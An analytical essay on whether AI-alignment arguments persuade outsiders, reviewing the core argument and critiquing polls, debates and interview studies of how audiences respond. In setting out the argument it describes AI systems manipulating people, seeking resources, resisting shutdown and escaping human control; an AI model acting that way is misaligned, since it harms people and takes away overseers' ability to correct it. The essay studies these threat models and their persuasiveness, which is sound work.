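# Do the best arguments about AI alignment persuade outsiders, and what follows if they do not?

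## The arguments, the outsiders and what counts as persuading them

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The alignment community consists of the researchers, writers and funders who think a capable enough AI system with the wrong goals could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. One of the community's older organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Soares (2017), its executive director at the time, told an audience at Google that MIRI thinks about AI over the long term and works to give people the knowledge they will need by the time advanced systems arrive.

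Members of the community disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. They call a person's estimate of this probability their P(doom). MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. *The problem*, MIRI's statement of the case, was posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the community's discussion takes place. One commenter there thought its reasoning about the speed of AI progress was faulty, and would have objected less to the milder conclusion that the risks are very large and survival is uncertain.

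Many informed outsiders have heard the arguments about AI alignment and remain unconvinced. An outsider is anyone who did not come to the question through the alignment community, and a sceptic is someone who has met the arguments and gives their conclusion a low probability. Many outsiders are not sceptics because they have never met the arguments. The arguments may be weak, the sceptics may reason badly, or the community may be wrong about the world even if its arguments look good. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about which arguments persuade which people. Before collecting it, researchers have to specify the argument, the listeners and the result that would count as persuasion.

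### The central argument

The argument closest to the community's core stands first in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Slightly reworded, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare.
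3. Developers will make or select the systems to be highly competent, more so than people, and the systems will therefore gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. So AI systems will mainly control the future, and they will direct it in ways at odds with human welfare.

The word "goal" in the first premise does not imply feelings or an inner life. A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that it selects moves that lead there, and the essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* uses this comparison to explain what an AI system's aims might be. It also gives the example of an assistant told to get a great television for a great price, which might negotiate with people or even manipulate them. MIRI expects such systems partly because goal-directed behaviour is worth money and the leading companies are openly trying to produce it. Its second reason, which it considers deeper, is that solving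 problems over a long period and pursuing a goal are essentially the same thing, so a developer cannot have much of one without the other.

The orthogonality thesis supports the second premise, about human welfare. It holds that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is meant to answer the natural objection that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be clever enough to see why it should not. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so someone can accept it in full and still expect developers to instil good goals. The premise therefore needs further support.

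*Why ASI alignment is hard* gives that support in three steps (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work). People cannot specify exactly what they want such a system to be, build exactly what they specify, or know exactly what they have built. As an example of the first problem, a system ordered to end all human suffering could do so by painlessly ending human life. *The problem* (2025) adds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing which goal it will have is no reason to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely. The strength of this argument depends on how far training narrows the range of goals, which sceptics dispute.

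The third premise joins two claims, that the systems will be highly competent and that competence will bring power. The link between them is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Without this link, a system with bad goals might be no more than a faulty product. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) finds no reason to expect artificial agents to share human motives such as a lust for power, but it holds, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. A system that designs medicines and one that trades shares would both do better with more computing power and worse if somebody switched them off. Conflict can arise without malice, because people control resources the systems could use and can switch them off.

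Each premise contains the word "will", but few people are certain of any of them. Suppose a listener gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, and gives each of the next two 0.8 assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability of all three is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the listener finds each premise likely but the conclusion only about as likely as not. A listener who gives each step a probability of 0.5 ends at one in eight. Neither listener accepts the conclusion as stated, but both have more than enough reason to worry.

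### Which argument, and which outsider

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki version by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, illustrates many of the other nine arguments for lay readers. The "second species" argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and its illustration is the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Two arguments concern a gradual loss of control. In one, people hand most decisions to more competent machines and end up like a child king among his advisers. In the other, events speed up as in a game of Tetris until nobody can respond in time. The remaining six are based on the opacity of trained systems, destructive competition, new weapons that AI could help people invent, what some people would do to others' futures if AI gave them enough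 power, the general rule that large changes carry large risks, and the opinions of experts.

So "the best argument" is ambiguous unless a writer specifies which argument they mean and what it is best at. The argument that persuades the most listeners may not be the one that gives them the most accurate idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

The choice of arguments affects what a test can show. The argument about new weapons works just as well if every AI system obeys its user perfectly, so it can convince a reader that AI is an existential risk without teaching them anything about alignment. The appeal to expert opinion gives the reader a reason to defer to experts, but no reasoning about machines to follow. AI Impacts reports that the median members of relevant expert groups often give figures such as 0.4% to 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and it notes that most of these groups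 have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. The ten arguments also can't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence since, as AI Impacts warns, some of them describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts.

The outsiders who matter most to this dispute are members of the public, AI researchers, professional or prize-winning forecasters, philosophers and government officials. They know different things and are likely to object to different parts of an argument. An AI researcher can judge the claim that people will fail to instil good goals against years of experience training systems. A forecaster will probably ask how often predictions of this sort have come true. Philosophers readily grant that a conclusion follows from its premises, then look for a premise that fails. An official may care less about the probability than about how a ministry could act on it. Members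 of the public have few ways to check any premise and may reasonably go by who is speaking.

In *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, the philosopher Hu illustrates the difficulty with a case in which two groups hear the same valid argument with true premises. Neither group believed the conclusion beforehand. The first group accepts the premises, with good reason, and comes to believe the conclusion. The second remains unconvinced because it thinks some of the premises are false.

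Some evidence suggests that real audiences split in this way. *Doxastic biases and arguments for religion and other things*, a blog post, reports a study by the philosopher De Cruz of how people rate arguments about God. Atheists rated the arguments against God as stronger than agnostics did, and agnostics rated them as stronger than theists did. For the arguments in favour, the order was reversed. This pattern doesn't show whether people became atheists because they found those arguments strong, or find them strong because they are atheists. Either way, one group's verdict is a poor guide to another's, so a text that worries the general public may not change the views of machine-learning researchers.

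### Soundness, persuasion and the ideal audience

An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Soundness doesn't determine whether an argument persuades anyone, because people can reject a sound argument or accept an unsound one.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is sound. It establishes that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Very few people can follow it. Hu imagines presenting it to a group of politicians, and it would presumably convince none of them. Most people who believe the theorem do so because mathematicians vouch for it. It would be strange to call the proof a failure because its reasoning persuades so few people directly.

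The opposite case is an old argument that space is infinite. If space were finite, the argument goes, it would have an edge, but it can't have an edge because one could always ask what lay beyond it. Many people have found this compelling, but it is unsound, because a finite space need not have an edge. The surface of a globe, for example, has a limited area and no border. Space may still be infinite, since a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it.

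Soundness is hard to judge in the alignment dispute because people disagree about whether the premises are true. Actual listeners' reactions are an imperfect guide too, since they reflect haste, loyalty and confusion as well as the quality of the reasoning. It therefore helps to consider a third property, whether the argument would persuade listeners free of these defects. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed a standard of this kind in *The Problem of Evil* (2006) to judge whether the suffering in the world provides a successful argument against the existence of God.

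Van Inwagen first considered stricter standards, which Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) recount in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*. One required a knockdown argument, which he illustrated with Robert Nozick's youthful notion that a person who understood the premises and still refused the conclusion would die. Another required the argument to convert a determined opponent. Van Inwagen thought that no argument for a substantive philosophical claim could meet either standard. Under his own standard, an argument succeeds if its proponent could use it, in an ideal debate, to bring an audience of ideal agnostics to believe the conclusion while an equally able opponent does everything possible to prevent this. Everyone present is as intelligent and honest as a person can be, and has unlimited time and patience. The agnostics lean towards neither side and want only to get the answer right.

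In an earlier essay, *The Problem of Evil*, van Inwagen (2005) has each debater ask only whether the agnostics will accept a premise, not whether the opponent will. By this measure, the success of an alignment argument depends on how people who had not already taken a side react to it, not on whether a famous critic rejects it or a believer finds it irresistible.

An argument can pass the test and still be unsound. Van Inwagen draws his agnostics from our time and culture, so they share its errors, and Hu points out that a successful argument may therefore have a false conclusion. Van Inwagen gives the example of an argument that space is infinite, which could have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but might fail today because many scientists now regard a finite space without a boundary as a real possibility.

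The severity of the standard is also a problem. Van Inwagen concludes that every known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails it, because the best ones have circulated for years among capable philosophers without producing agreement. If he is right, the alignment argument could fail the standard and still be no worse than other philosophical arguments. Fischer and Tognazzini prefer a milder version, in which an argument succeeds if it makes a neutral listener somewhat more inclined to accept the conclusion. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, keeps the ideal audience and asks which standard of proof it should apply: more likely than not, substantially more likely than not, or beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna leans towards the weaker two.

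Whether an argument about risk counts as persuasive depends on these choices. A listener might raise their estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 10 per cent after hearing the central argument. The argument has failed if the goal was to bring them to MIRI's figure of over 90 per cent. But the *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* aims only to convince readers that its scenarios are likely enough to take very seriously, and by that standard the argument may have succeeded completely. A report that an argument "worked" is close to meaningless unless it states the proposition and the size of the shift.

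Neutrality is harder to define for AI than for theology. Van Inwagen's agnostics regard a claim and its denial as equally likely. An agnostic of this kind would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, ten times the upper figure that AI Impacts gives for its expert medians. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest that in general the listener's starting inclination should match the objective probability of the claim. That is sensible advice, but the objective probability is the very thing in dispute here. A practical substitute is to find people who have not thought about the matter, record their initial views and measure how far the arguments change them.

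Real listeners are imperfect stand-ins for ideal ones. Van Inwagen treats long discussion among philosophers as a fair approximation to the ideal debate. The blog essay *The Success and Failure of Arguments* (2010) objects that philosophers are more like prosecutors and defenders than jurors, and that their profession rewards them for finding new ways to disagree. It also raises the question of how many jurors an argument must win. If 499 of 500 impartial listeners accept it, the one refusal looks like noise, but no threshold below unanimity is obviously right. William Hasker goes further in his review of *The Problem of Evil* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* and calls the ideal of neutral, impartial reason a myth.

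These objections count against treating any actual group as the ideal jury, but an investigator can still use the ideal to decide which results to discount. Hanna observes that convincing people by exploiting their biases or incompetence is no sign of a successful argument. Hu similarly separates an argument's logical force from the effect of a moving story or a trusted speaker. If readers grow more worried after reading a page about AI, the cause may be its reasoning or simply the five minutes they spent thinking about extinction. Likewise, readers whose views do not change may have found a flaw in the argument or may only have skimmed it.

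Four questions remain, and each depends on the answer to the one before. How can we test an argument on people so that the result reflects the argument? What have such tests found among the public, AI researchers and forecasters? When the arguments fail to persuade, is the problem with the premises or with the people judging them? And how much should that failure lower a believer's confidence that the danger is real?

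## How to test an argument on people who have not heard it

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its list of ten arguments on the American public and published the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It polled about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven short texts, reported whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

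In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent gave the same answer twice. Among those who read one of the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors. The poll is still a good example of how such a test works, because AI Impacts changed the design between rounds and the results changed too.

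### Whom to ask and what to ask them

To test how an argument affects newcomers, a researcher needs people who have not heard it. Members of the public come closest, but they already have opinions. Before reading anything, AI Impacts' participants gave an average probability of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. A commenter under the post doubts that they meant it, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Some participants may also have had milder outcomes in mind, because "substantially disempowered" could describe a world in which machines run most things and people live well. If participants' first answers partly expressed unease, a change in those answers is hard to interpret as a change in belief.

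Other samples have other drawbacks. AI researchers, whom Field tested with randomly assigned readings, have often heard the arguments already. People who attend a talk about AI have chosen to hear about it. Paid online panels are cheap and can supply thousands of people, but some participants skim the text.

AI Impacts relied on participants to report whether they had understood the text. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online, gave each a packet of articles about AI and asked comprehension questions after every article. They then discarded anyone with fewer than 7 of 9 correct answers, which left 815 of 900 responses. This keeps out skimmers, but it removed 38 of the 200 people who read one packet and only 9 of the 200 who read another, so the remaining groups may differ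 in more than what they read. A reading test before random assignment would avoid this problem.

Asking readers for a probability is the closest measure of the claim under test, but the direction of a change means little without the starting point. Of all the texts in AI Impacts' poll, the one on expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It told readers that experts give extinction a substantial chance, for example 5 per cent. As the same commenter pointed out, a reader who began well above 5 per cent might have accepted the argument and lowered their estimate towards the experts' figure, which would count as a failure to persuade.

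Changes in probability are easier to interpret than ratings of how compelling an argument is, although the ratings seem more direct. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the ratings matched the changes in probability only loosely. One participant gave a text 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26 per cent to zero.

Support for a policy can rise without any change in belief in the catastrophe, since a person may favour regulating AI because of jobs or privacy. Sympathy is an even less reliable guide to belief. The climate experiment in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) used AI-written messages to make people care about those living in 2050. Readers felt more empathy, but the researchers detected no change in their support for climate policy or their charitable giving, so a study that measured only empathy would have reported a success. A test of an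 alignment argument could include a small behavioural measure, such as whether participants donate part of their payment or ask for more to read. But the main outcome should be the probability participants assign to the catastrophe, and the researcher should commit to it beforehand, because a study with five outcomes is more likely to find an effect by chance. Campaign research, such as Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), aims instead to find messages that win support.

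### Counterarguments and control texts

In van Inwagen's ideal debate, an opponent answers every point. AI Impacts' first round slightly resembled this, because each text listed counterarguments under the main argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts cut the counterarguments from the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose overall.

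If each of the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds and did not randomly choose who saw counterarguments, so some other difference between the rounds may have contributed.

It's also unclear why counterarguments would have this effect. They may have been better than the arguments, or readers may take any objection, however weak, as a sign that the case is doubtful. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving some readers a strong objection and others a weak one. A commenter under the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, hoping this would cancel out the effect of simply seeing an objection.

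A researcher who wants to measure first impressions can present the argument alone. To learn whether people still believe it after reading criticism, the researcher has to include counterarguments. This seems more useful to know about AI risk, because anyone who stays interested in the subject will soon encounter counterarguments.

When estimates rise after people read an argument, some of the rise might have happened anyway. People who give an extreme answer through haste or accident tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, which is called regression to the mean. Some participants also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Researchers therefore use a control group, whose members do everything the others do except read the argument. The difference between the groups is then the effect of the argument, because anything that would have happened regardless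 happens in both.

Studies of persuasion by chatbots have used several kinds of control. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared people a language model had tried to persuade with people who had no persuasive conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories, and its control group discussed subjects such as cats versus dogs. A chat about pets controls for regression to the mean, but not for the effect of reading a page that announces a threat to humanity, whatever reasons the page gives.

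AI Impacts included a control argument, an irrelevant or deliberately poor argument that shows how far people move for reasons other than an argument's quality. Like the other ten texts, it was headed as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising probability estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts took this as "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise.

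That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The rating question did not specify which claim the argument was supposed to make compelling, and the music text is a decent argument that AI will matter in music. A participant could rate it highly and still see that it has no bearing on extinction. The text's low rank on probabilities fits this reading, but only about 45 people read each text, so its rank on either list may be due to chance.

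### Recording the answers

AI Impacts had some participants type a probability, some move a slider and some press a button for a range such as 5–25 per cent. People with sliders changed their answers far more often, in both directions. AI Impacts suggests this is because it is hard to hit the same number again on a slider if you don't remember it.

Giving people buttons for ranges of probability lowered their first answers. AI Impacts suspects that seeing buttons for less than 1 per cent and 1–5 per cent made low answers feel more acceptable. Buttons also distort changes, because a person who goes from 6 to 24 per cent presses the same button twice, while a person who goes from 24 to 26 presses a new one. To calculate an average, AI Impacts replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, which turns 5–25 per cent into about 11.

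Asking participants to type a number avoids most of this. If everyone answers in the same format and the researcher assigns the texts at random, any remaining noise should affect all the groups alike. The researcher can then compare only the final answers, as UK AISI did with opinions after the conversation. But people's initial answers vary a great deal, so it still helps to collect them, provided the researcher also collects them from the control group.

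AI Impacts asked for the second probability straight after the argument, and Hou and colleagues asked their questions just as soon, so neither result shows whether a change of mind lasts more than a few hours. A better test would be to contact everyone again after a month or so, including the control group, because otherwise the effect of a month of AI news could be mistaken for a delayed effect of the text. The people who answer the second time may also be those who found the subject most interesting, so the researcher should report how many dropped out of each group.

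### How many people a test needs

If the 20 and 15 per cent in AI Impacts' main round refer to all 500 participants, 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. A sign test ignores the size of each change and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if every mover were equally likely to go up or down. Under that assumption, the expected number of upward moves among 175 movers is 87.5, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 (half the square root of 175). The observed 100 is 1.9 standard deviations above that. The probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is about 0.06, or about 0.07 by exact calculation. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that the texts moved people upward at all is only suggestive.

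A sign test also compares the result with a coin flip, when the proper comparison is with people who read a control text. How many people would that take? AI Impacts' post does not give the spread of the changes, so suppose that they have a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points at the 0.05 threshold. The number needed in each group is

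n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 1.3² ≈ 2,090.

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the chosen threshold and 0.84 to the chosen chance of success. AI Impacts had 500 people and eleven texts, or about 45 people per text. If the true spread were 10 points, each group would still need about 930 people.

By the same formula, the smallest difference the poll could reliably detect with 45 people per group is about 9 points. Pooling the readers of all ten real arguments and comparing them with the music group lowers this only to between 6 and 7 points. So the poll could have detected a large change in people's views but not a small one, and a small change is a more realistic hope for a paragraph of text.

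This is also a reason to distrust the ranking. Under the same assumption about spread, eleven equally effective texts with 45 readers each would typically show a gap of about 7 points between the best and the worst by chance alone. The arguments that raised probabilities most were about harmful human aims, dangerous new tools and the speed of events, followed by those about badly directed AI agents, including the central alignment argument. That order may not mean that people find human misuse of AI easier to believe in than misaligned AI.

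### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of the audience before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

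About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9. The median exaggerates the change. Participants chose among seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares coded by their midpoints, and the midpoints in the middle of the scale are 20 points apart, so the median moved by only one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times.

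The less people knew about the subject, the larger the average change was. The counts below are calculated from Kestin and Soares's percentages.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
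| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone matched | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the topic before.

Kestin and Soares attach a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 to the overall shift. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the observation is that 29 of the 35 people who moved went up. Under the first hypothesis each mover had a 29-in-35 chance of going up, and under the second each had an even chance. The ratio is therefore

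(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

This comparison is slightly biased toward the first hypothesis, because Kestin and Soares took its rate of 29 in 35 from the same data it is meant to explain. Treating every possible rate as equally likely beforehand lowers the ratio to about 590 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the answers did not drift at random.

But this ratio only compares the best-fitting rate of upward movement with a coin flip. A gifted speaker with a bad argument could move most of an audience upward just as easily, so the ratio is not evidence about whether Soares's argument is sound. To judge soundness from the audience's response, we would need to know how much more probable a 29-to-6 split is after a sound argument than after an unsound one from an equally good speaker. If the split is about equally probable in both cases, the ratio of those probabilities is close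 to 1, however large the first ratio is.

The event is also weak evidence about what caused the shift. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour of a different talk about AI. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its median answer beforehand was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Half of those present are missing from the matched sample. People answered the second poll just after listening to a speaker who hoped to convince them, which creates pressure to agree even when the poll is anonymous. The speaker also co-wrote the study, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the exercise, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

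Kestin and Soares discuss several of these limits. They also point out that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and they treat this as evidence of genuine changes in belief. They may be right, but people who have been talked into something false also tend to become more confident.

The experts are the most interesting group, but their results are the weakest evidence. Of the ten, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human goals better because they learn from human data. But two people who change their estimates at random will move in the same direction half the time. And someone who already knows an argument should not change their estimate on hearing it again, whether or not it is sound,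 because their first answer already takes it into account. The eight experts who kept their estimates may have heard nothing new that evening.

The familiarity scale also has a weakness, because attendees rated their earlier exposure only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed their idea of how much they had known. Asking before the talk would have been easy.

### Wilson's readers and the Munk Debate audience

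The answer scale can also make an argument look more persuasive than it is. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 from a paid online panel. Each person read one of four short texts and reported whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic AI risks and their views on regulation. The average session took three minutes. 79 per cent reported more concern and 81 per cent more support for regulation, and Wilson concludes that public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable.

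Wilson assigned the texts at random, which is a strength, but every group read something alarming about AI and none read a control text. He also did not measure concern beforehand. Instead, he asked people to judge their own change, which invites them to report one. The answer scale had one option for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern. A person answering at random would therefore report more concern 60 per cent of the time and average 1.0 on Wilson's scoring, which runs from −1 to 3. His participants averaged 1.5, and 79 per cent reported more concern. Those results are better than chance, but the 79 per cent is much less impressive when the baseline is 60 per cent rather than zero.

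The random assignment does allow a comparison between the texts. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest on concern, at 1.88, and an explanation of literal-minded goals and instrumental convergence scored lowest, at 1.24. With 25 readers per text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The text about expert opinion scored second highest, at 1.52, though AI Impacts had found expert opinion the worst of its arguments. The two results don't have to conflict. Wilson's text also mentions a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a reader might learn from that figure that experts are more worried than they expected, yet still lower their own estimate because it had been carelessly high. The text would then appear to succeed if readers were asked about concern but fail if they were asked about probability.

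At the Munk Debates, a series of public debates in Canada, the audience votes before and after hearing both sides. In June 2023 the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it against Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The organiser's results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), records a swing of 3 points against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A commenter under von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) copied out the organiser's full tally, which was 67 per cent in favour before the debate and 64 per cent after.

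The audience tally from Munk Debates (2023) shows a net change of 3 points. That could come from 3 per cent of the audience switching sides, or from 23 per cent switching one way and 20 per cent the other. The tally therefore doesn't support the organiser's announcement that only 3 per cent changed their opinions. In AI Impacts' poll, 35 per cent of people changed their answers, but the shares moving up and down differed by only 5 points.

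Even the net figure is doubtful, because the voting system failed during the final vote and the organiser collected votes by email, so the people who voted after the debate may not be the same as those who voted before it. If each vote had come from a separate random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a difference of 3 points or more in about one case in six. The debate is poor evidence that Bengio and Tegmark lost ground, and slightly better evidence that they did not gain much. It can't show whether their argument was at fault, because the audience also heard two able opponents and two-thirds of it already agreed with the motion before the debate.

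### A test with a planted flaw

One study can include random assignment, a comprehension check and a proper comparison text, and Hou and colleagues' experiment has most of these. They tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They prepared matched pairs of packets with the same content in different words. For example, one version called recommendation systems "smart engines" and the other called them "complex sets of algorithms". Because the versions differed only in wording, any difference in readers' responses could be attributed to the wording, but the responses hardly differed.

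Hou and colleagues gave a separate group a packet about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, which they called the Doomsday packet, to check that reading could change views at all. The 97 people in the analysis came away with a less favourable opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether the packet changed their views on whether humans will lose control of AI, the outcome closest to the alignment argument.

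Here Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group's answers before and after reading, but did not compare its changes with those of the other groups. The result on safety testing has a further weakness, because participants answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterwards, always in the same order. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The result on social impact is more secure, since that question was the same both times.

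Matched texts would be more useful in the alignment dispute if the versions differed in the quality of their reasoning. A researcher would take a strong version of the argument and write a second with the same length, tone, examples and conclusion, but with one faulty step. *Just the Facts* similarly removed one ingredient of a persuasive conversation at a time to see whether persuasion weakened without it.

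For example, the strong version might include the claim that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so a system with a harmful goal would have a reason to acquire them. The flawed version would include the reverse inference, that any system that seeks resources must have a harmful goal. This is a plain mistake, because a system that runs a hospital well also needs supplies.

A believer and a sceptic should agree in advance that the flawed step is worse than the original. A jump from "a clever machine could have bad goals" to "it probably will" would be a poor choice of flaw, because commenters under von Wendt's post accuse the alignment community of making that jump in its own argument.

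The researcher would then randomly assign people to read the strong version, the flawed version or an unrelated text. Suppose average estimates rose by 6 points after the strong version, 5 after the flawed one and 1 after the unrelated text. Compared with the unrelated text, the strong version would have added 5 points, and the flawed version, which lacks a crucial step, would have added 4. Most of the persuasion would therefore have come from something other than that step, perhaps the examples or the alarming conclusion. If the increases were instead 6, 1 and 1, readers would have been following the reasoning closely, and their response to the strong version would deserve more weight.

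Such a test has to be large. With the same assumed spread of 15 points, detecting a difference of 3 points between the two versions takes about 390 people in each group, and detecting 1 point takes about 3,500. Researchers can add a smaller test in which they show people both versions in random order and ask which conclusion follows better from its premises. If 61 or more out of 100 choose correctly, they are unlikely to be guessing. This task is easier, however, because people know there is a flaw to find, and a reader who can spot it when asked may still miss it on an ordinary page.

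The researcher should do the same with an argument *against* AI risk. People may notice a bad inference only when they dislike the conclusion, and a researcher who planted flaws on only one side could mistake that habit for careful reading. It would also help to measure reasoning skill on unrelated puzzles before anyone sees a text. The researcher could then look separately at the best reasoners, who are the closest an online panel can come to van Inwagen's ideal agnostics.

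If readers respond equally to both versions, their reactions are no evidence of whether the argument is good. If they do tell the versions apart, they are judging at least part of the logic, but they may still have no way to judge the premises. A careful reader can catch a reversed inference in a paragraph about AI without any idea whether developers will learn to give their systems good goals. People who train such systems for a living can better judge that.

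## How AI researchers have responded to the arguments

AI researchers know from experience how training can go wrong, but only in existing systems, and the argument is about more capable ones. Many researchers also depend on AI for their careers. A researcher who rejects the argument may have found a flaw in it, or may never have encountered a serious version of it.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who supports alignment work but is not an AI researcher, interviewed 97 people about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

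Gates put two arguments to AI researchers. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The instrumental-incentives argument, an application of instrumental convergence, was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is also dangerous. The researchers were split on both arguments.

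In the most common objections to the alignment argument, some researchers expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI, or to catch them in testing before release, while others thought nobody would design an objective that caused them. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, which suggested to them that the danger is limited, and some thought that alignment does not have to be perfect. In making these objections, researchers did not deny that a machine could have bad goals. They responded similarly to the instrumental-incentives argument, saying that developers would choose a training objective that created no such incentive, or that humans and other AI systems would keep watch.

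Each argument combined a prediction with the claim that the predicted outcome is dangerous. A researcher who thinks alignment need not be perfect can accept the prediction but deny that the outcome is dangerous. The split therefore doesn't show how many interviewees expected AI systems to do exactly what their designers intended.

Over a fifth of the interviewees disagreed with an earlier step in the reasoning. They thought humanity would never build AI with roughly human-level general abilities, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), mostly because they could not see current progress leading to it. Those who found either argument valid usually expected AGI at some point, as one would expect, since people who think a machine will never exist have little reason to worry about controlling it. Another 17 interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned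 AGI.

Gates asked 58 people whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41 per cent) said it had. But Gates added the question only in later interviews and tended to avoid it with people who seemed unmoved, especially if they also seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the share falls to 24 out of 97, or 25 per cent. The 24 may also include people who changed their minds only about something unrelated to danger.

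Some evidence in the transcripts does not rely on self-reports. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, so these people had probably revised their view as they talked. Four of the nine moved only from "never" to more than 200 years away.

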